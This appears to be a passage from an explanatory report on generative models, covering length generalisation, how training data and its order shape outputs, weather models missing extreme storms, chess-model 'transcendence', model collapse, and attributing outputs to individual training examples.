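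The table gives scores out of 100 on a simple test of finding one fact in a long text and on RULER, a broader set of tasks. The dropout rate was 30%.

| Tokens | One fact, no dropout | One fact, dropout | RULER, no dropout | RULER, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 | 74.1 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 100 | 1.1 | 50.6 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40.2 |
| 32,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 25.5 |

With dropout, the model found the fact even in texts of 256,000 tokens, but its RULER score fell steadily and was lower at the original length. The results also depended on where the dropout step was placed in the network. With the step in its usual place, the model scored 82.2 for finding one fact at 8,000 tokens and only 6.2 at 16,000.

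Vasylenko and colleagues also found that too much training harms length generalisation. A smaller transformer trained with weight decay, a common setting, did best on long texts after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps, then got worse. They interpret this as overfitting to the training length.

Developers usually avoid the problem by adding longer sequences to the training data, but this only raises the limit. On a test of learning from examples in the prompt, a version of SmolLM3 trained this way scored 78.2 at 64,000 tokens and 4.6 at 128,000.

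Success also varies with the structure a task requires. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, using nine ways of encoding position. The transformers generalised on 6 of 16 tasks. They could decide which of two symbols was more common and look up what had followed an earlier symbol. They failed when one lookup depended on the result of another, and when they had to match two kinds of nested brackets. Musical form may pose similar difficulties, since a piece can have phrases within sections and a theme that returns after a contrasting part.

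Most of these experiments tested how well models process long inputs. A model that writes a long piece must handle both unfamiliar positions and its own errors, so its results could be worse.

### Why SMDIM's scores stay level while its form decays

Xu and colleagues report that longer pieces from SMDIM, the masked diffusion system that sometimes produces extreme pitches, usually keep a smooth melody from note to note, but their themes and overall organisation deteriorate towards the end. Yet the researchers' main quality score stayed almost constant when they generated traditional Chinese music at lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

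The two findings are compatible because the score does not measure form. It compares generated and real music on seven attributes:

- the number of different pitches
- how often each pitch occurs
- the range from the lowest to the highest pitch
- the time between the starts of notes
- the length of notes
- their loudness
- their density

If someone cut a 16-bar tune into single bars and shuffled them, the pitches, note lengths, loudness and density would stay exactly the same. The time between notes could change only where two bars meet. The shuffled tune would score almost the same on measures of these features, although its theme and sections would be gone.

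A listening test came closer to measuring form. Fifteen people with musical training rated clips from SMDIM and four other systems. All five systems got their lowest marks for clarity of structure, with 7.09 out of 10 for SMDIM and 6.98 to 7.03 for the others. The test included no music by human composers, so it does not show how far these marks fall below those for human pieces. It is also unclear how long a piece has to be before its form decays. Xu and colleagues list the generated music as 16 bars long, which would last about half a minute at a moderate tempo, but the test clips lasted about 150 seconds.

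Xu and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over the denoising steps. This could involve a form of exposure bias, because SMDIM is trained to fill gaps in real music but fills gaps in its own output during generation. However, it fills positions in no fixed order, so accumulated errors should affect the beginning of a piece as much as the end. Unfamiliar positions are also an unlikely cause, since the model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the outputs in the length test were no longer than that.

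The Mamba layers may better explain the decay. They pass information along the piece in a compressed state, so details of the opening theme could be lost before the final bars. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they show the decay in one example without measuring how common it is. Researchers could first compare bars at different distances, as Bjare and colleagues did for folk tunes, and check whether the last bars of SMDIM's pieces repeat earlier material less often than the last bars of real pieces. They could then replace the Mamba layers with attention layers and see whether the difference disappears.

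## How the content of the training data shapes the output

Researchers can measure the influence of training data by training the same network on different data and comparing the outputs. The effect depends heavily on what they change in the data. Training a music model on more songs makes its notes more realistic, but training an image model on hundreds of thousands of pictures with six dots does not teach it to draw exactly six.

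### The amount of data

In *SymPAC*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained the same next-token music model three times, on about one million songs, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth. Other programs had converted the songs from recordings into notes for vocals, guitar, piano, bass and drums. The model had about 86 million parameters and could choose among all 128 MIDI pitches.

They generated 800 pieces at each size and compared them with 3,000 songs kept out of training. One comparison used the highest pitch in each bar. It measured the difference between generated and real music with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

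D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of bars in the two sets of music whose highest pitch is x. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. If half the bars in one set peak at pitch 60 and half at 64, while the other set has 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.14.

| Part | All songs | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | 0.175 | 0.267 | 0.417 |
| Vocals | 0.159 | 0.246 | 0.325 |
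| Guitar | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.377 |
| Piano | 0.123 | 0.171 | 1.000 |

The highest notes became less realistic in every part as the data shrank. The divergence rises whether a bass part climbs too high or stays too low, so this result does not show that the smaller models wrote more unplayable notes. Chen and colleagues report only one result per size, so the effect of chance is unknown.

Other measures changed less regularly. The lowest guitar note per bar (0.127, compared with 0.197 for the full set) and the order of sections such as verse and chorus were closest to real music when only 10% of the songs were used. The average over seven measures of the bass part rose from 0.180 with all the songs to 0.867 with 10%, but one measure, the largest number of notes in a bar, accounts for nearly all of the increase. Without it, the average rises only from 0.14 to 0.20. The divergence becomes very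 large when one set of music contains values that rarely occur in the other, so a few unusual bars can dominate it.

A model may also need much less data to follow an instruction than to get its notes right. When Chen and colleagues specified a chord progression, the output matched it 87.2% of the time with the full training set, 86.9% with a tenth of the data and 74.0% with a hundredth.

### Transposed copies

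Designers with few songs often add transposed copies, which repeat each tune at a higher or lower pitch. Suppose they transpose the folk melodies from the earlier example, which run from pitch 55 to 79, into all 12 keys by shifting them by every step from −6 to +5 semitones. The lowest note is then 55 − 6 = 49 and the highest is 79 + 5 = 84. This widens the observed range from 25 pitches to 36 without adding any new tunes.

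The new pitches are rare. If all 25 original pitches were equally common, each made up 4% of the notes. After transposition, pitches 60 to 73 still have 4% each, but the shares fall towards the edges, to 0.33% each for 49 and 84. Every copy keeps the span of its original, at most 24 semitones, so no training tune contains both 49 and 84. A model could still write both in one piece, because training on separate tunes does not prevent it.

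All these pitches lie within the guitar's limits of 40 and 88, so transposition does no harm here, but it can in music for several instruments. Chen and colleagues decided against it because it distorts each instrument's pitch range. For example, a shift of −6 would move the note of a bass guitar's lowest string from pitch 28 to 22, which the instrument can't play. Training would then raise the logit of that unplayable note, because it appears as a correct note in the altered data. Designers can avoid this by discarding the copies that leave an instrument's range.

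### Counts and combinations

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models trained on scenes with exactly three objects typically generated two to five, with a slight tendency towards too many. A shortage of examples cannot explain this, because the experiments used between 100,000 and a million training images, while the features being studied had at most 500 possible values or combinations.

The size of the error depended on the feature. The models reproduced an object's position much more precisely than the proportion of red in a disc, and they reproduced that proportion more precisely when it was 10% or 90% than when it was 50%. They also tended to draw objects too large. When the training images had either two or ten objects, the outputs looked like a mix of outputs from two models, one trained on each number. Researchers could therefore predict much of the result from experiments that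 trained on a single value, except when two values were so close that the model merged them.

Those models drew new combinations, such as a yellow cube, after learning from about 80 combinations but not from about 20, possibly because storing 80 separately takes more features than representing colour and shape. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, a network that represents colour and shape separately needs 20 features to describe all 100 combinations. That is as many as it would need to store 20 combinations one by one, but far fewer than it would need to store 80. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar condition for language models. A model that favours simple solutions can combine facts that no single source contained together, if learning the common structure is simpler than memorising every case.

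To produce a new combination, a model must get all its features right at once. Suppose a partly trained model gets colour, shape and size right half the time each, independently. It then gets all three right in only 12.5% of its images. When it gets each feature right 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 73%. The ability to produce new combinations can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even if the model learns each feature at a steady pace.

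Diffusion models have another source of new combinations. In Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory, distant regions of an image develop separately, so the model can combine features from those regions in new ways. This is useful if a designer wants yellow cubes, but it can cause errors if the data follow a rule, such as the matching colours in the four-block images of Finn and colleagues.

### Storms missing from the record

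In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training data lack the most extreme events. They removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. FourCastNet uses the state of the atmosphere to compute a single prediction for six hours later, then repeats the process from that prediction. Because it does not sample from a range of possible outcomes, the experiment shows how a network handles extremes it has not learned from, but not how often a generative model would sample them.

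The data covered 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, where a lower value means a stronger storm. They removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. This took out a quarter of the data, a far larger change than leaving out a single image or artist. Other versions of the data left out storms this strong only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. For comparison, the researchers removed a random quarter of the data while keeping all the strong cyclones.

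Researchers trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter missing | About as good as with the complete data |
| Strong cyclones missing everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
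| Strong cyclones missing in one ocean basin | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

Removing a random quarter of the training data did little damage, so the size of the training set cannot explain the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that a storm would begin to strengthen, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit. If a storm was already past that limit when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one. The failure did not show up in measures of average accuracy, because these networks forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others did.

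These networks' training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressure as low as in a Category 5 cyclone. Sun and colleagues explain that those storms arise from different physical processes and have a different relation between pressure and wind. Checking each variable separately can therefore make an event look familiar even when the training data lacks its combination of values.

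Strong cyclones in another ocean were more useful because the same processes drive them. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on the complete data. They could still learn from strong storms in the rest of the world, which made up about half of those removed in the global version.

### A record rainfall in Dubai

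The same distinction may explain a successful forecast. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. About 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 km. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, while a third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm.

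The researchers distinguish extrapolation, learning from weaker storms in the same place, from what they call translocation, learning from equally strong storms elsewhere. The training data contained many storms of the same kind in other regions, with as much rain or more. To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the researchers capped their rainfall at 30 mm, left the data for Dubai unchanged and trained the model further. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

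Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast had relied on translocation. The experiment supports this, but removing the storms and training from scratch, which they considered too expensive, would have been a cleaner test. The altered data understated the rainfall from heavy storms rather than simply leaving those storms out, so further training on this data could also have suppressed an ability to extrapolate.

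Models can also underpredict extreme rainfall when their training data include stronger examples. In five storms of the same kind with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included one with 126 mm. This is partly because such storms are rare, and partly because squared error favours cautious predictions when the position of the rain is uncertain. For Dubai, FuXi's forecast rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, when the position was more certain. The training data were the same in both cases, so the missing extremes cannot be the only cause of the low forecasts.

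Some newer weather models produce many possible forecasts, which makes them more like generative models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. One, FGN, predicted storm tracks better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. This result is encouraging, but the study was not a removal experiment, and a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

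*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, which generates a set of complete storms from six hours of observed rain. The paper calls it an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any they were trained on. Testing on a random split of the data, as is usual, cannot resolve this because the training and test sets may contain equally extreme storms.

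### Models that outplay the players they learned from

A model can exceed its sources in quality without producing anything outside their range. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess chess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the record of a game character by character, without seeing a board or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always makes its most probable choice, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

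If k players contribute equally to every position, a model that fits their games perfectly gives each move y in position x the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Sampling from this average at a temperature of 1 gives the average quality of the players, which cannot be higher than the best player's. A lower temperature can change this, because it works like a vote. Suppose the players find the best move in a position 40% of the time. In one case, their errors are spread evenly over six other moves, so each gets 10%. In the other, they all tend to make the same mistake, which gets 60%.

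| Temperature | Best move, varied errors | Best move, same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.125 | over 99.9% | 4% |

When the players make different errors, the best move is still their most common choice, even though they miss it more often than they find it. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most common move more often, so it plays worse than the players if that move is an error they share.

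Some of the higher ratings could come from fewer illegal moves, since a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. But Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to judge the moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which the 1000 model chose Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and different players make it at different moments.

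Unlike the models trained on lower-rated players, the 1500 model did not play better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data contained too little variety. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player has systematic weaknesses that a 2000 player does not. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the moves did become less varied as the maximum rating rose. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so this measurement leaves out the stage where many games are decided.

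Another possible explanation is that 1500 may be close to the limit for a network of this size without access to the board position, since the 1000 and 1300 models reached about the same level despite their different data. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help distinguish the two explanations. If variety is the cause, the larger 1500 model should still play no better than the players whose games it was trained on.

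Abreu and colleagues tested the vote in a more controlled experiment. They made up facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on ten million short texts by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

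Real experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can fail. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to be more accurate than every source, which works if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 90% of the texts on their own subject, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time on both subjects, even at temperature 1. If both write equally often about both subjects, the model is right only 60% of the time. Designers can therefore change a model's accuracy by changing who contributes most on each topic, without correcting any texts.

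All of these results can come from moves and answers already in the data. The chess models combined the better choices of many players in one game, and did so more reliably than any single player in the data. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human ability.

### Training on generated data

Low temperature can do harm when a model's outputs become the next model's training data. Suppose a model samples at temperature 0.5, and a second model learns its output perfectly and also samples at 0.5. The result is the same as sampling from the first model at 0.25, and a third generation corresponds to 0.125. The table of chess moves therefore also shows three generations of this process, in which varied errors disappear but a common error grows from 60% to 96%. In music, the same process would favour the most common way to continue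 a tune and remove unusual ones, including good ones.

Rare cases can disappear even at temperature 1. Suppose one folk tune in 10,000 is in an unusual metre, each new model learns only from 10,000 tunes generated by the previous one, and every model gives each metre a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. The chance that the first generated set contains no tune in the unusual metre is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the metre is missing from a set, it never returns, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. In a real network, softmax still gives the metre a small probability, but the training data no longer contain any example that would raise it.

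Faults can accumulate in the opposite way. Suppose every model reproduces the faults in its training data at the same rate and adds a new fault to 2% of the remaining outputs. The table compares training each later model only on the previous model's output with training it on an equal mix of that output and faultless real examples. The first model learns from real data in both cases.

| Generation | Generated data only | Half real data |
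|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 3.9% |

Real examples keep the fault rate from rising indefinitely, but it still settles at almost twice the first model's rate. The calculation assumes a temperature of 1 and unchecked outputs. A lower temperature would suppress a fault that is always less likely than the correct choice, and a filter would remove only the faults it can detect.

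Even a first-generation model can learn the errors of other programs. The training data for *SymPAC* came entirely from automatic transcription. If a transcription program regularly mistakes an overtone for a note an octave higher, the music model learns that note as part of the style. Comparing the model's output with held-out songs does not reveal the error if the same program transcribed those songs, because the false notes count as correct.

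In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues mention the danger of model collapse, which can occur when models are repeatedly trained on their own output. They considered adding artificial strong storms to the data, but wrote in 2025 that no one had yet shown that generative models could produce realistic extremes beyond their training sets. They regard storms from physics-based simulations as more promising, because the equations contain information about strong storms that is missing from the weather record. It is still difficult to place such a storm in a realistic global weather pattern without causing errors elsewhere in the forecast.

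## How much a single training example matters

When Sun and colleagues removed every strong cyclone from a weather model's training data, its forecasts of the strongest storms got much worse, but this does not show how much any one storm contributed. A single example matters to an output if the output would have been different without it. Artists who want credit or payment for generated pictures care about this because it could connect a picture to their work.

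### What an exact answer costs

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the leave-one-out effect of example i as

Δᵢ = V(x; θ_{D∖i}) − V(x; θ_D)

Here θ_D is the parameters of a model trained on the whole data set D, and θ_{D∖i} is the parameters of a model retrained without example i. V is any number that describes how a model behaves on the output x, such as its loss. To compare generated images directly, researchers must also start both models from the same noise, since different noise would give different images even from the same model.

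Measuring exactly how much one example matters requires retraining the model without it, because each training update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced. An example used early affects every later step, and no part of the finished network contains that example alone. For 50,000 images, measuring every leave-one-out effect takes 50,001 training runs. If each run took an hour, one machine would need almost six years.

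Most methods therefore estimate the effect. They give each example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. They then work out how an output measure f responds to a tiny change in the weight, and assume that the response continues in a straight line down to 0:

f(without i) − f(with all) ≈ −∂f/∂wᵢ

If raising an example's weight from 1 to 1.01 raises f by 0.0002, the derivative is 0.02, and the method predicts that removing the example lowers f by 0.02. Influence functions, a common family of methods, usually approximate this derivative from the finished network. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates it through the entire training run and reports nearly perfect predictions of how language models and image classifiers change when random parts of their training data are removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that such a calculation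 takes about as much computation as training itself. A linear prediction can still mislead when examples can replace each other.

### Removing data by switching off networks

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (August 2026), Dai and Gifford avoided both retraining and estimation by using a diffusion ensemble of many networks, each trained separately on a different part of the data. At every sampling step, the program averages the networks' predictions. To remove an image's influence, it switches off every network trained on that image and samples again from the same noise.

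The parts must overlap so that removing one image never removes another. Four networks can handle six images if each image goes to a different pair.

| Image | Networks that learn from it | Networks left after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Removing A leaves networks 3 and 4, which between them have learned from all five other images. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of networks, so 22 networks are enough for 705,432 images. An earlier version of the study, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), used 22 or 24 networks in its main ensembles and trained each on about half the data.

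For each generated image, Dai and Gifford made every version that results from removing one unit of training data. A unit was a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. They call the largest distance between the original and any of these versions the counterfactual radius. If this radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. On logarithmic scales, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when distance was measured pixel by pixel, and 59% when it was measured with OpenCLIP, a network that compares the content of images.

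One example in the paper shows a generated picture with 744 alternatives, each made without the works of one artist. The 2024 version lists the collection with 744 artists as only 1,336 images, so this example comes from the small end of the range. One artist can matter at this size. The training picture closest to one output was a painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing his works changed the output considerably. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another output was by Thomas Jones, and removing all his works left that output largely unchanged. Only two of the 24 ensembles removed works by artist. The smaller collection consists of faces and the larger one covers many subjects, so size alone may not explain the difference.

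The Jones example also shows that similarity is weak evidence of influence. To measure how often it misleads, Dai and Gifford attributed each output to the most similar training image and then removed the unit containing that image. If the new output was still closest to the removed image, the attribution had probably been wrong. They calculated a false attribution rate as

FAR = p₁ / p₂

where p₁ is the share of attributions that stay the same after the attributed unit is removed, and p₂ is the share that stay the same after a random other unit is removed. For example, 45% and 90% would give a rate of 50%. In two series of 62 ensembles, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

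### How far the result reaches

To test whether the radius falls only because a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger training set, Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 units at every size. Removing a unit took out about three images from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192, but the radius still fell as the set grew. It also fell when the networks used every image equally often during training, and in ensembles that followed text prompts.

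A harder problem is that removing one image switches off about half the networks in the ensemble. This can change the output for reasons unrelated to the image, which would make the radius too large. This effect probably also depends on the amount of data. Pai and colleagues found that networks trained on separate sets of images learn nearly the same distribution once the sets are large enough, so it then matters less which networks are switched on. The radius may also be too small, because only half the networks learn from any given image, and averaging them with the rest could make an ensemble less likely to copy than a single network.

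Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, retrained from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digit images with one image missing each time. The radius fell again, so the ensemble cannot be the only cause. But this check covers only a fourfold increase in training set size, on very simple images.

The 2024 version also compares the two methods on sets of 384 images, checking whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight most similar ones. They did for 272 of 1,024 outputs with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show that both methods picked the same images.

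Of the 3,731 digits that Dai and Gifford generated in pure black and white, 14 stayed identical whichever unit was missing. According to the 2024 version, this ensemble had 20 networks, each trained on about a tenth of the data, and 190 units of about 316 digits each. Removing a unit therefore switched off only two networks instead of the usual half, which makes an unchanged output more likely.

Commercial image generators learn from up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble was trained on. Dai and Gifford conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute the output of current diffusion models to a single image, person or artist. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it assumes that the trend continues and that a large single network behaves like an ensemble. Semafor's headline, *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), extends the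 claim to generative AI in general, but the study tested only diffusion models. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether the result holds for large language models.

### Many examples together

A group of training examples can matter even when no single one does. Suppose 100 training photographs show windmills, and a model needs at least 20 of them to learn to draw a windmill. Removing any one photograph has no effect on this ability, so the 100 individual effects add up to zero, yet a model trained without any of the photographs cannot draw windmills. A method that adds up the estimated effects of single examples would miss the effect of the group.

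Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy causes the falling radius, and they say their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups. *GUDA* (2026) takes that approach and examines how a model would behave if it had never learned from a whole group, such as an artistic style.

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) show how much a well-chosen group of training images can matter. They trained single diffusion networks and estimated which training images had most influenced each generated image. Then they removed the top 2%, retrained the network and generated the image again from the same noise. To save time, they did this for 20 images at once, so they removed up to 40% of the training data. Removing a random 40% barely changed the images.

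Their method, MUCS, reverses the usual question. It trains a copy of the network to forget the generated image, then checks which training images the copy has become worse at reconstructing. The score of a training image is the average over 100 noise settings of

(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁| + ε)

where L₁ is the original network's loss on that image, L₂ is the copy's loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 scores about 0.09, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 scores only 0.02. The program uses the same noise for both networks and every training image, because random differences in noise would otherwise hide the small changes in loss. Without this precaution, performance fell by 19% in a test on captioned photographs.

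The table shows how reliably removing the most influential images changed the output more than removing random images did. A value of 0.5 means that removing the influential images had no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 means that it always had more.

| Training images | Best earlier method | MUCS |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.786 | 0.897 |
| Paintings (ArtBench10) | 0.762 | 0.843 |
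| Captioned photographs (COCO) | 0.720 | 0.757 |

These results are compatible with the falling counterfactual radius. For CIFAR10, 2% of the data is 1,000 images, and the test does not show that any one of them was necessary. Serrà and colleagues mention royalties for musicians as a possible use. Such scores could be used to share a payment among 1,000 songs, but not to support a claim that the model needed one particular song.

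Estimates also look less reliable on a different test. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 random halves of a data set and checked whether attribution scores could predict which halves gave a lower loss on a generated image. On CIFAR10, the rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.11 for D-TRAK, which uses the network's gradients, and 0.07 for their own method, which compares image patches without access to the network. A perfect method would score 1. Serrà and colleagues reject this test as unreliable and consider retraining after targeted removal the only sound test, so researchers don't yet agree on how to tell whether an attribution method works.

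### Copied and duplicated images

A model can copy particular images even when the average training image has little influence on its output. In 2023, researchers generated many images with diffusion models and filtered them to recover more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people and company logos. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even models trained on about a billion images can produce near-identical copies, and give a rate of around one in a million generated images. At that rate, a service that generated 10 million images a day would produce about ten near-copies.

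Duplicates in the training data make copying more likely. In the formula for the ideal score, 100 copies of an image together have 100 times the weight of an equally close image that occurs once. Removing one copy leaves 99, so the output would probably stay the same. Researchers using the leave-one-out test would find no single file responsible, even though the output is plainly a copy. To detect the influence, they would have to remove all 100 copies together.

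Removing duplicates before training should therefore reduce copying but may make the remaining influences easier to trace, as Dai and Gifford also suggest. They also raise a legal argument that a company could make: if an output does not depend on any one work, the model did not need access to that work. Duplicates weaken this argument, because a small radius can also mean that the model had access to many copies of the same work.

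### Copied and new text

For text, researchers have mostly measured copying by searching the training data for a model's word sequences. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) did this for four early models, including GPT-2, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* Because people also repeat common phrases, they used human text from outside the training data as a baseline. The models combined neighbouring words in new ways less often than people did. Their overall sentence structures were at least as novel as people's, yet they sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical, but it fairly often contradicted itself or had other problems with meaning.

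*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) found a different pattern in Pythia, a later family of models with public training data. In Pythia's output, sequences of more than four tokens were new less often than in human text, while shorter ones were new more often. Larger models copied more, as did models whose sampling settings favoured likely tokens. The two studies used different models, training data and human texts, so there is no single rate of copying for language models.

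Neither a copied sequence nor a similar image is enough to identify a source. Thousands of documents may contain the same six words, and removing one of those documents would change little. A long passage found in only one document is much stronger evidence of the source, because the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance.

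## How the order of training data affects the model

Two models trained on the same examples can behave differently because the examples came in a different order. Training adjusts a model's parameters after each small batch of examples, and later adjustments can partly undo earlier ones.

A model with a single parameter, d, can show the effect of training order. It writes a low-pitched tune with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) and a high-pitched one otherwise. At the start, d = 0, so both are equally likely. Each low tune in the training data raises d by η(1 − p), and each high tune lowers it by ηp, where η is the learning rate. The table gives the share of low tunes the model writes after training on 100 low tunes and 100 high ones.

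| Order of the training tunes | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All low tunes, then all high ones | 14% | 48% |
| All high tunes, then all low ones | 86% | 52% |
| Alternating | about 50% | about 50% |

At the higher learning rate, the second group of tunes more than reverses the effect of the first. At the lower rate, neither group moves the parameter far, so the order hardly matters. A real network has millions of parameters and can store low and high tunes partly separately, so it usually loses less of its earlier learning than this example does. Researchers call a large loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

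### How much each update counts

Most large language models learn with AdamW, an update rule that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step before it adds the new update. Because of this shrinking, known as weight decay, the finished parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, plus a remnant of the starting values. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the following formula for the weight of update i:

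cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ (1 − ηⱼλ)

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay strength, T is the number of steps, and the product runs over all later steps. The factor ηᵢλ reflects the size of the update when training adds it, and the product is the fraction that remains after weight decay shrinks it in later steps.

Suppose training takes 3,000 steps and ηλ is always 0.001. The last update has a weight of 0.001. The first shrinks 2,999 times, so its weight is 0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00005. The last update therefore counts about 20 times as much as the first.

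Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which changes how much each update contributes to the final model. Suppose ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, falls linearly from 0.001 to 0 over 3,000 steps. An update's weight in the final model is then approximately 0.001 · v · exp(−1.5v²), where v is the fraction of training still to come. This weight is largest at v = 1/√3, near step 1,270, because weight decay shrinks earlier updates more and the lower learning rate makes later ones smaller from the start.

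The next table shows the share of the total weight that belongs to the last 300 of the 3,000 updates under four schedules with the same peak rate. The cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the rate constant and then lowers it at the end, here in a straight line over the last 300 steps. The calculation leaves out the short initial warm-up.

| Learning rate schedule | Share of total weight in the last 10% of updates |
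|---|---|
| Constant | 27% |
| WSD, falling to a tenth of the peak | 16% |
| Cosine, falling to a tenth of the peak | 4% |
| Straight line to zero | 2% |

A developer who saves the best data for the last tenth of training gives it about eight times as much weight with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule as with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero. This weight is an incomplete measure of the data's influence, because each update suited the parameters at that moment and may be of little use once later training has changed them.

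### Testing a finished model on its training data

To measure how well a model retains data from each stage, Bergsma and colleagues go back through its training batches in their original order and calculate the finished model's loss on each one:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

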